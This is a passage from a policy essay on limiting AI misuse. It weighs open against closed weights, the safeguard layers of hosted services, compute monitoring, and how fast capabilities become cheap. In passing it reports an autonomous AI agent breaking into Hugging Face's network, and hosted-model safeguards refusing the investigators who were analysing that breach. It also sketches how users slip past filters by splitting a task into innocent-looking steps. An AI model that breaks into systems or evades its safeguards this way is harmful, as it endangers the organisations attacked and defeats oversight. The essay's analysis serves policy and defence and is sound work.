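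A more promising idea is to publish models that never learned the dangerous material. Much hazardous biological knowledge consists of particular findings and procedures, which a developer can filter out of the training data. Thinking Machines reports early evidence that this lowers scores on tests of harmful capability while leaving unrelated abilities intact. Anyone who fine-tunes the model then has less hazardous knowledge to recover. But a capable model might still infer what the filter removed, and the approach seems harder to apply to cyberattacks, where the dangerous skill is close to ordinary programming.

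Keeping weights unpublished does little to prevent misuse if thieves can steal them. Developers' frameworks therefore tie security requirements to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's framework requires security controls for a model with "High" capabilities, and at "Critical" the company must halt development until its controls meet a stricter standard. The weights have to stay secure for as long as the model remains dangerous, in every data centre where it runs.

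### The layers of a hosted service

A company that keeps a model's weights closed can put several barriers between a malicious user and a harmful answer. The first is an identity check, which can be as slight as a login and a payment card. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the published documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that all four tie requests to an authenticated account. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows for identity documents and biometric data in some circumstances. These checks are less thorough than the full checks banks make, and the account holder may be a business whose customers the provider does not know.

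The next layer is trained refusal, where the model declines to help. CTC Sentinel reports a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of models' responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity, despite safeguards against this. Refusal is also the only layer contained in the weights. A developer can publish a content filter alongside an open model, but a malicious user can leave it out.

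Users of a hosted service can't switch off the provider's filters, which are separate programs that inspect requests, answers or both and block what they classify as harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates these filters as very effective, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. They also vary widely between providers. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers, OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers call separately, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. A law that required only "output filtering" could therefore mean quite different things at different companies.

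Filters usually judge one exchange at a time, so users can sometimes get a harmful result by splitting a task into steps that look innocent. Account monitoring may catch this by looking at many requests together, and the provider can then slow, suspend or close the account. OpenAI keeps logs for this purpose for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 60 or 90 days depending on the model. Some business customers have permission to leave no logs, which protects their confidential data but also removes the evidence that monitoring would use to detect misuse.

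These layers work better together, but how much better depends on whether they miss the same requests. If each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets through all three, but if the same disguise gets past every layer, one in ten still does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high.

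The last layer loosens restrictions for people who have shown they can be trusted. OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand its vetted programme to thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify their identity online, while businesses apply through an OpenAI representative (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Approved users meet fewer refusals in legitimate security work. Those in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software for weaknesses.

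Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The reasoning is that a question about a software flaw can be dangerous or useful depending on who asks it, and refusals and filters are based on the text, which doesn't identify the asker. However, the programme also creates a more dangerous model whose safety depends on the vetting. OpenAI says it may limit access where it can't see how customers use the model, for instance when they leave no logs or reach it through another company's platform.

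### Which measures are feasible now, and against whom

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, covers twenty measures that a government or company could apply when people use a model. Major providers already run the technology behind fifteen of them, including account identification, usage records, filters, rate limits and suspension. Two more could be ready in two or three years, two need longer research and one is speculative. Most of the least developed measures would let an outsider verify which model produced an answer and on what hardware. So a regulator could require most of these controls today but would often have to rely on the provider's own assurance that they were working.

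Ansari also rated each measure against adversaries with low, medium and high resources. The high-resource group includes states. The adversary could be either a user of a hosted model or a "deployer", meaning whoever runs the model and serves it to others. The table gives the number of measures, out of twenty, that Ansari considers adequate.

| Adversary's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
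|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

For any given adversary, some measures don't apply, so thirteen out of twenty is better than it looks. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based largely on companies' documentation. A second rater who checked the readiness of seven measures agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

Hosted services plausibly prevent misuse by a lone novice fairly well, and by a well-funded group much less well. A state that runs a model on its own hardware avoids nearly all of a hosted service's safeguards, because the filters, records and account bans belong to a provider it no longer uses. Anyone who downloads a capable open-weight model avoids them in the same way, with far less money.

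### Monitoring computing power when people use a model

Providers might also detect misuse by how much computing power it uses. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of networks has to run a model many times, and one who wants better results from a given model can let it work longer or try repeatedly. If large-scale misuse needs a lot of inference, the companies that supply the computing power could notice it.

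Much of what providers need to control access already exists. The four providers in Ansari's survey measure how much text each request uses and cap each customer's usage. Egan and Heim have proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy compute for advanced AI development, as banks do, and Ansari thinks similar checks could apply to inference. They would also cover some users of open-weight models, since people without suitable hardware have to rent it.

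Training customers are few and make large, long commitments, whereas inference consists of a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software. An attacker can spread the work over several accounts or providers. Heavy use isn't suspicious in itself, because a software company may use as much as a criminal gang. The existing caps are also generous. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest paid tier 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day if the requests are short.

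Ansari adds that better methods keep reducing the computing power dangerous tasks need, so a limit set for today's models will gradually stop catching anything. Some networks also split a single request among machines in different places. Monitoring everyone's queries threatens privacy more than monitoring a few training runs does, and Ansari considers it legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

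The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Attacking more targets takes more computing, but someone seeking advice on growing a pathogen might need only a few hundred answers, which would not stand out in a usage record. For biology, providers have to rely on filters that recognise the subject and on checks of who is asking.

### Stopping harmful uses while leaving others alone

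Supporters of these measures say their main advantage over a training limit is that they can block harmful uses and leave the rest alone. A developer who controls access can serve a cancer researcher and refuse a terrorist. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who doesn't want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could strip medical text from the training data, which would make the model worse for everyone, or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. On Anderljung and Hazell's measure, turning those customers away should remove a larger share of the harm relative to the share of the benefit lost.

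In practice, access controls don't perfectly separate malicious users from legitimate ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that enforcement against suspicious accounts can hinder useful safety research, and that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited. Withholding weights separates the two groups less well, because law-abiding users also lose the ability to run the model privately, alter it freely or keep it after the company withdraws it.

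In July 2026 dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, wrote a joint letter opposing American restrictions on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei, who didn't sign, agrees with the letter that open weights help competition and give customers more control. He disputes its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

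Hosted services can recover part of what users lose when weights are closed. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says that fine-tuning on a company's servers captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the company monitor use and revoke access. Researchers could also examine a model's internal workings under supervision. But Thinking Machines acknowledges that outsiders learned that trained refusals are shallow only because they could study open weights directly. If developers closed every capable model, the public would depend on them to admit such faults.

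The most obvious objection to structured access is the power it gives developers. A company that decides who may use a capability might decide badly, or in its own commercial interest. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. In this view, publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Powerful organisations may also gain most from free access, since employees, for example, can hardly use workplace surveillance software on their employers. This is a good answer to the idea that open weights automatically spread power, but it depends on public oversight that mostly doesn't exist yet. OpenAI says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", though it still decides, through its programme, who gets the strongest tools.

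### The problem of a single lax developer

Careful developers may achieve little because, as Özcan and colleagues point out, a model that one company considers too dangerous to publish can come from another with minimal evaluation. Frameworks like Meta's are voluntary, and Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Meta published its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own framework.

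Supporters reply that very few developers can build a model near the frontier, so an agreement would need only a handful of companies and their governments. Özcan and colleagues want common standards for when developers may publish, and Amodei wants mandatory testing that extends to China. But all of these developers would have to comply, and the Chinese companies that publish most of the capable open-weight models have strong commercial reasons not to.

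A training limit has the same weakness but also one advantage, since a government can deny chips to a foreign company that it cannot stop from publishing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access to models may undermine safety, treats pre-release tests and staged deployment as a first filter that works only alongside other controls. Ansari cites a related argument by Gomes that restrictions on open weights only move the risk elsewhere unless governments also control the hardware.

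Closed weights and access control work only until an open-weight model catches up, which the Singapore Consensus estimates takes several months. Those months can still be valuable in cybersecurity, because vetted defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before criminals get a similar one. They would help much less against a new pathogen. Amodei expects that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years even in the best case.

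## The case that every restriction is temporary and defences matter more

A single uncooperative developer can undermine any of the three restrictions, so some specialists conclude that restrictions only delay misuse and that governments should put most of their effort into making society harder to harm. If they are right, a restriction's value depends mainly on how much defenders do before it stops working.

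### Toner's argument against nonproliferation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner criticised the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by securing chips, weights and models in use. She accepts most of the plan's premises, including that AI could make it much easier to sabotage critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people would try, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. But she thinks governments can't indefinitely stop a given capability from spreading, and would seriously damage freedom by trying.

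She distinguishes two possible policy aims. A government with a "frontier target" cares about the best models at the time and can track them by watching a few enormous training runs. A government with a "fixed-capability target" cares about one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Preventing misuse is a target of this second kind. Once one developer has reached a given level, others can match it for less money every year, so the government has more and more people to watch.

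Toner imagines what would have happened to nuclear controls if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept falling. Inspectors would have begun with enrichment plants and ended up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. In AI, she says, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

Toner instead proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread, and Toner values the current lag of months or years before open equivalents of private frontier models arrive. Better forecasting of dangerous capabilities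 would also let them start preparing sooner. She judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Toner would support restrictions that delay proliferation by a year or two, and she suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation would settle for that.

Her argument assumes that some developer reaches the dangerous capability, which a worldwide halt of the kind Barnett has in mind would try to prevent. Even under a halt, better algorithms would slowly weaken the limit unless governments also restricted research, as Scher and colleagues propose. A halt might well outlast the other restrictions, but only with the kind of surveillance Toner wants to avoid.

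### Why a huge budget may stop buying a large lead

Toner's argument relies only on the cost of a fixed capability falling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the stronger claim that cheap models will eventually perform almost as well as the best models available at the time.

Their mathematical model compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation count for 2.8 times as much. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's 14-fold.

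To turn compute into performance, Gundlach and colleagues use a formula from earlier research on how models improve with scale:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective training compute in FLOP and L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. More compute reduces only the first term, by about 30% for each tenfold increase. Each cut applies to a smaller remainder, so a leader who has already removed most of the avoidable loss gains little from spending more on compute.

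Both developers start with 10^20 FLOP, which gives a first term of 0.85. The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years, when its first term is 0.22 and the meek developer's is 0.42. After ten years the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.09. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and with an older estimate of 0.057 the peak comes after about ten years.

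Most people want to run a good model rather than train one, and for them the gap with the best models closes faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed sum can run a model nine times larger each year. Their price data fit this fairly well. On a standard test, models costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) had moved much closer to the best models. Their evidence on training is inconclusive. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small and large models seemed to stay constant or even widen.

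The convergence result describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it would hold for models trained on data made by other models or by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. Such models can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain. This caveat matters more now than in 2025 because developers have put much more compute into reasoning training. A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. A leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with several steps that must all succeed, and in a contest a slightly better competitor may win nearly every time. Breaking into a well-defended network is a contest with many steps, so the theory is particularly weak for cyberattacks.

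Even if the leader never lost its advantage, the $1,000 model would keep improving and would eventually pass any fixed level of danger. The size of the lead still matters because it affects whether defenders with the best models can stay ahead of attackers with cheap ones, so convergence would hurt anyone relying on that defence. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which trusted organisations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them, though small groups could also use it to accumulate power.

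### Reducing the harm after a capability has spread

If dangerous capabilities will spread despite restrictions, society needs other ways to limit the harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that change which models exist and who can use them from adaptation, which reduces the harm a given capability does once it has spread. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. Heim and Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, also helped write the main arguments for governing compute and limiting misuse, so some of the same people favour both adaptation and restrictions.

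Adaptation can act at three points, which Bernardi and colleagues illustrate with spear phishing, where a criminal sends an employee a personalised fraudulent message to steal company secrets. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by hiding staff contact details. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training or by letting very few people open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company might plant false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't trust what the thief sells. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the equivalents include better detection of intruders, networks for sharing information, and spare capacity with plans for rapid repair. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well each of these measures would work.

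These defences work whether an attacker trained, downloaded, stole or rented the model. They also don't restrict legitimate users, while a filter on virology questions may hinder students and people fighting disease.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can delay the spread of such models by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open weights, hosted models and perhaps the publication of research, and might have to do the same for the next powerful technology. All this protection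 would depend on a single chokepoint, and one advance that made training cheaper could remove it.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their main historical evidence from computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and the response was to pay people for reporting flaws, build better browsers and operating systems, and patch faster. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. They came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, that 15-year-olds could for a time take down major websites, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended. This history is a reason for optimism about software, but it is weak evidence about epidemics.

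They also explain that governments have done so little because resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company with one order. This counts against their own proposal too, because a government too disorganised to prepare will waste whatever time it has. Resilience also puts the costs on hospitals, schools and taxpayers, whereas a restriction would put them mainly on the companies that create the risk.

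Others want both restrictions and defences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* made societal resilience a fourth pillar of its agenda because misuse was growing despite efforts to prevent it, and Özcan and colleagues say that preparation should reinforce model governance, not replace it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) links the two by making the acceptable risk from a release depend on how much harm society can absorb. By that standard, a model that is safe to publish in a well-prepared country could be too dangerous in a badly prepared one, but publishing it makes it available in both.

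### Whether open models help defenders

Advocates of open weights argue that restrictions can make people less safe. The joint letter of July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by early August. It concedes that open weights carry real risks, but argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since thieves can breach them and outsiders may not notice their faults.

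Many of the signatories sell chips, rent out computing power or build products on free models, so an American ban would cost them money. The letter contains no measurements of whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) offers better evidence. The company hosts a large share of the world's open models, and in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its network. Investigators wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards on hosted frontier models blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and stolen passwords in the records never left the company's network. A few days later, OpenAI said that one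 of its models had caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The case shows that safeguards can hinder defenders at a bad moment, but not that openness helps defenders overall. Hugging Face itself says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Vetted access of the kind OpenAI offers might have prevented the refusals, though Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive records to an outsider. Hugging Face also has hardware and expertise that a small hospital lacks.

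Whether restriction hurts defenders more than attackers depends on who can find a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this with three groups: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and ordinary defenders. When a model is restricted, each group waits a random time before it gets an equally useful one by another route. The baseline assumes an average wait of 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or distil a hosted model, and 1.43 years for defenders.

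With those waiting times, which are assumed rather than measured, sophisticated attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year and defenders a 50% chance. Immediate release therefore raises a sophisticated attacker's chance of having the capability at the end of that year by 39 percentage points and a defender's by 50. The larger gain for defenders supports openness, but an opportunistic attacker, who has almost no other way to get the capability, gains nearly 100 points. Whether release is the better choice then depends on how much harm opportunistic attackers do, how well defenders use the capability, and how much it matters that nobody can recall the weights. Commey finds that each of the four release policies in the model, from controlled access to almost unrestricted publication, is best under some assumptions.

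### Whether restrictions push people to less safe models

Hedlin argues that an American retreat from open weights would leave the open-model market to Chinese developers. Closed models can't replace open ones everywhere, because open models are often cheaper and give users more control. The United States has many safety researchers and about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity. Hedlin thinks it could develop safeguards that are hard to remove and spread them by releasing good open models.

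He proposes that the government promise in advance to pay developers for open models that meet performance and safety standards, with a budget in the tens of billions of dollars. Agencies would favour these models when they need to run their own, and developers of closed models would sell American rivals the right to distil them. He adds that China may find a joint safety agreement more credible if both countries have open models that it would cover.

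This could improve the models that businesses and universities use. It would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because a terrorist can ignore a safer American model and download the most permissive one available. Hedlin's plan also needs durable safeguards that developers don't yet have.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative moves people from services that somebody can audit to unofficial tools, foreign providers and models on their own computers. He cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is good evidence that office workers ignore bans, but weaker evidence about criminals, who have reason to avoid monitoring whatever the rules are.

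Gomes wants to build the controls into chips, which would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations and check in periodically with an authority. This is itself a restriction on computing power, and tying a model to registered installations is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download it. He accepts that older chips without these features would stay in use for years.

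### How long defences take

An adaptation buffer helps only if defenders finish in time, and past experience gives a rough idea of how long some defences take.

| Defence | A past case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, but many machines still lacked the patch in May | More than two months |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | The United States ordered a screening framework in October 2023, with its main requirement due in spring 2025 | About 18 months |
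| Detecting a new disease | The first known Covid-19 patients fell ill in early December 2019, and China reported the outbreak at the end of the month | Several weeks |
| Developing a vaccine | Scientists published the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020, and the first countries authorised tested vaccines that December | About 11 months |

Defences take more work than these cases suggest. Disease surveillance detects an outbreak within weeks only where laboratories already exist, and the Covid-19 vaccines built on years of earlier research. Defences that depend on rules can also be fragile, as with DNA screening, in which suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025, soon after the screening framework's main requirement was due, a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

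Commey's model also covers a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a capability before the public does. The window works only if they finish putting protections in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. The table gives the probability that they do, for different average defence times, if attackers take the baseline average of 1.05 years to find a substitute.

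| Average time to put the defence in place | Six-month window | Two-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 74% | 81% |
| One year | 32% | 50% |
| Five years | 8% | 16% |

Even a two-year window is usually too short for a slow defence, because attackers find another model before the defence is ready. Defenders would gain more from also slowing attackers' other options, by preventing theft, distillation and the release of similar models elsewhere. The argument for defences therefore partly supports restrictions too, especially where defences take longest.

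### Where attack may outrun defence

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI requires faster responses than anyone has prepared for. Toner also acknowledges that her strategy could fail if several new threats arrive at once, or if operators of critical infrastructure can't change their habits in time. It could also fail if somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all.

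In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both use the ability to find flaws, and a company that has written a fix can send it to millions of machines almost for free. AI can also speed up the response to attacks. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes systems that learn what normal activity looks like and contain a threat before anyone notices it. The weak point is installation, as WannaCry showed, and a hospital with old equipment may stay exposed long after a fix exists. But victims can recover from most cyberattacks, and attacks happen often enough for defenders to learn from them. Restrictions that give defenders several extra months could therefore prevent a lot of harm if somebody pays for the patching.

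In biology, knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't give defenders a tested vaccine or a factory to produce one. A pandemic could also do enormous damage before anyone had learned much from it. But attackers have slow physical work to do as well, which gives defenders an advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments can screen orders and track dangerous materials now, whatever happens to AI. These measures can stop an attack before any disease spreads.

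If restrictions fail, there may be no time to develop a defence against the specific pathogen. Toner therefore favours some preparations that don't depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly increase production. Most of these take years to build, so delaying the spread of a biological capability by six months helps little unless the work has already begun.

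## How quickly a given capability becomes cheap to reach

A limit on training keeps a dangerous capability from someone only while they can't afford to train a model that has it, or can't do so without getting caught. Every year, better methods and cheaper chips reduce the compute and money this takes. Supporters and critics of training limits disagree first of all about how long the limits can keep working.

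### Why cheaper training helps both leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how a developer turns money into operations by buying or renting chips, then turns those operations into performance by training a model. The paper's formula for performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested, f_h depends on chip prices and f_a depends on training methods.

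When either conversion improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can train a model that reaches it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The largest spenders benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead while others reach the level of performance they used to have.

The cost of training a model to a given capability can fall quickly. Training a program to classify pictures from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell almost fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

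Because of the performance effect, dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of a few rich developers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that the leaders' better models might help defenders. But having a better model matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add almost nothing. Some harmful tasks may have a similar ceiling. If a model already gives a novice all the advice they can use, a better model would make little difference to them.

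### How much less compute each year

Estimates of how much algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given capability range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Anson Ho collects the main estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). He also led the most cited study, from 2024, which covered 231 language models and only the main stage of training. A newer study he led, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), placed 179 models on a single scale of capability. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works.

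| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Main stage of training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly the main stage | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models, leaving out distilled ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest model yet at each level of capability | 16-fold | |
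| MIRI, weighted average | Cheapest model yet at each level of capability | 60-fold | |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training, including later stages | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Some ask how much advances in methods improve the best model a leading developer can build. Others ask how soon someone can match an existing model with less compute. Matching is easier because followers already know the goal is possible, can often work out how the leader reached it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. An attacker only needs to match an existing model, so the higher estimates are more relevant to misuse.

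The methods also have weaknesses of their own. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute while using the same methods, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of k is based on only twelve Llama models, and the factor is 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone.

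The MIRI analysis estimates the rate without using k. For each level of capability, it tracks the lowest compute used so far to reach that level and fits a line through the successive records. The compute needed falls 60-fold a year by a weighted average of the lines, and 16-fold by their median. The weights are subjective, and Scher, who wrote the analysis, settles on about 20-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

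Trend lines of this kind are based on a handful of models, so one wasteful training run can distort them badly. Ho's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. The likelier explanation is that xAI used far more compute than it needed for Grok 4, because if compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

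Estimates of progress also depend on whether researchers count distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out because a distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. That makes sense for measuring the quality of methods, but for assessing misuse, it may omit one of the cheapest ways to catch up. If a ban prevented anyone from training a stronger teacher, however, followers would lose this help, and progress might be closer to the lower estimates.

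Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that halves the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most past progress favored large runs in this way. In its experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The study attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates from these results that improvements that work equally well at any scale added only about 9% a year between 2012 and 2023.

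If that is right, someone with a small budget gains much less from new methods than the headline estimates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolated to runs many thousands of times larger. It also didn't test the effect of better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain between them, and Ho doubts that their designs differ enough to explain it.

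Prices for running models provide a rough check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at 13-fold. These figures partly reflect cheaper chips and, in some cases, fiercer competition. For open-weight models, better methods account for a fall of about 3.2-fold after correcting for hardware. Running a model isn't the same as training one, but the prices make the lower and middle estimates look more plausible than 60-fold. Ho's guess of 10-fold is a reasonable central figure for catching up, though his range runs from 2 to 50.

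### What cheaper chips add

Chips improve more slowly than methods. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses the chips' rated peak performance and values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay, which is less than an outsider would.

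The effects of the two trends multiply. If better methods reduce the compute required 10-fold in a year and chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar, the cost in dollars falls about 15-fold. Cheaper chips don't change which models fall under a compute threshold, because the threshold counts operations. But they let more people afford a training run of that size, so a regulator has more people to watch.

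### How long a small budget has to wait

Suppose training a model with some capability costs X today, an actor has a budget of B, and the cost falls r-fold every year. After t years the cost is X/r^t. Setting this equal to B gives the delay:

t = ln(X/B) / ln(r)

The table applies the formula to a capability that costs $500 million to train, about the estimated cost of Grok 4. The budgets and rates are illustrative.

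| Yearly fall in cost | Budget of $50 million | Budget of $5 million | Budget of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so an actor with a hundredth of the money waits only two more years at the middle rate. The rate matters a great deal. Over Ho's range, from 2- to 50-fold, the wait for someone with $5 million falls from 6.6 years to 1.2.

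If anything, the real wait would be longer. The formula covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it, the data or the skilled staff. It also assumes that the cost keeps falling at the same rate, even at budgets at which nobody has yet trained a comparable model.

Legal thresholds become less effective in the same way. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If methods improved 10-fold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 within the limit after about 2.7 years. However, that assumes Grok 4 needed all its compute. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba released the open-weight model Qwen3-235B in the same month, July 2025, after using an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 145.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure based on many tests, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, and the difference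 is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

The gap between the Qwen model's training compute and the treaty's limit is only about fivefold, which gives a delay of about eight months at the same rate. Both compute figures are estimates, and the one for Grok 4 is speculative. Even so, a delay calculated from the leader's compute may be several times too long, because X should be the compute required by the most efficient method available, which outsiders rarely know.

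By this arithmetic, a training limit could still delay people with small budgets by a few years. But they would have little reason to wait if they could download a model instead.

### Why a download usually comes first

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 analysis had put the lag at three months. The gap in May was 8 ECI points, which the leading models would need about seven months to gain at their recent pace of 14 points a year. The four-month figure may therefore slightly understate the lag.

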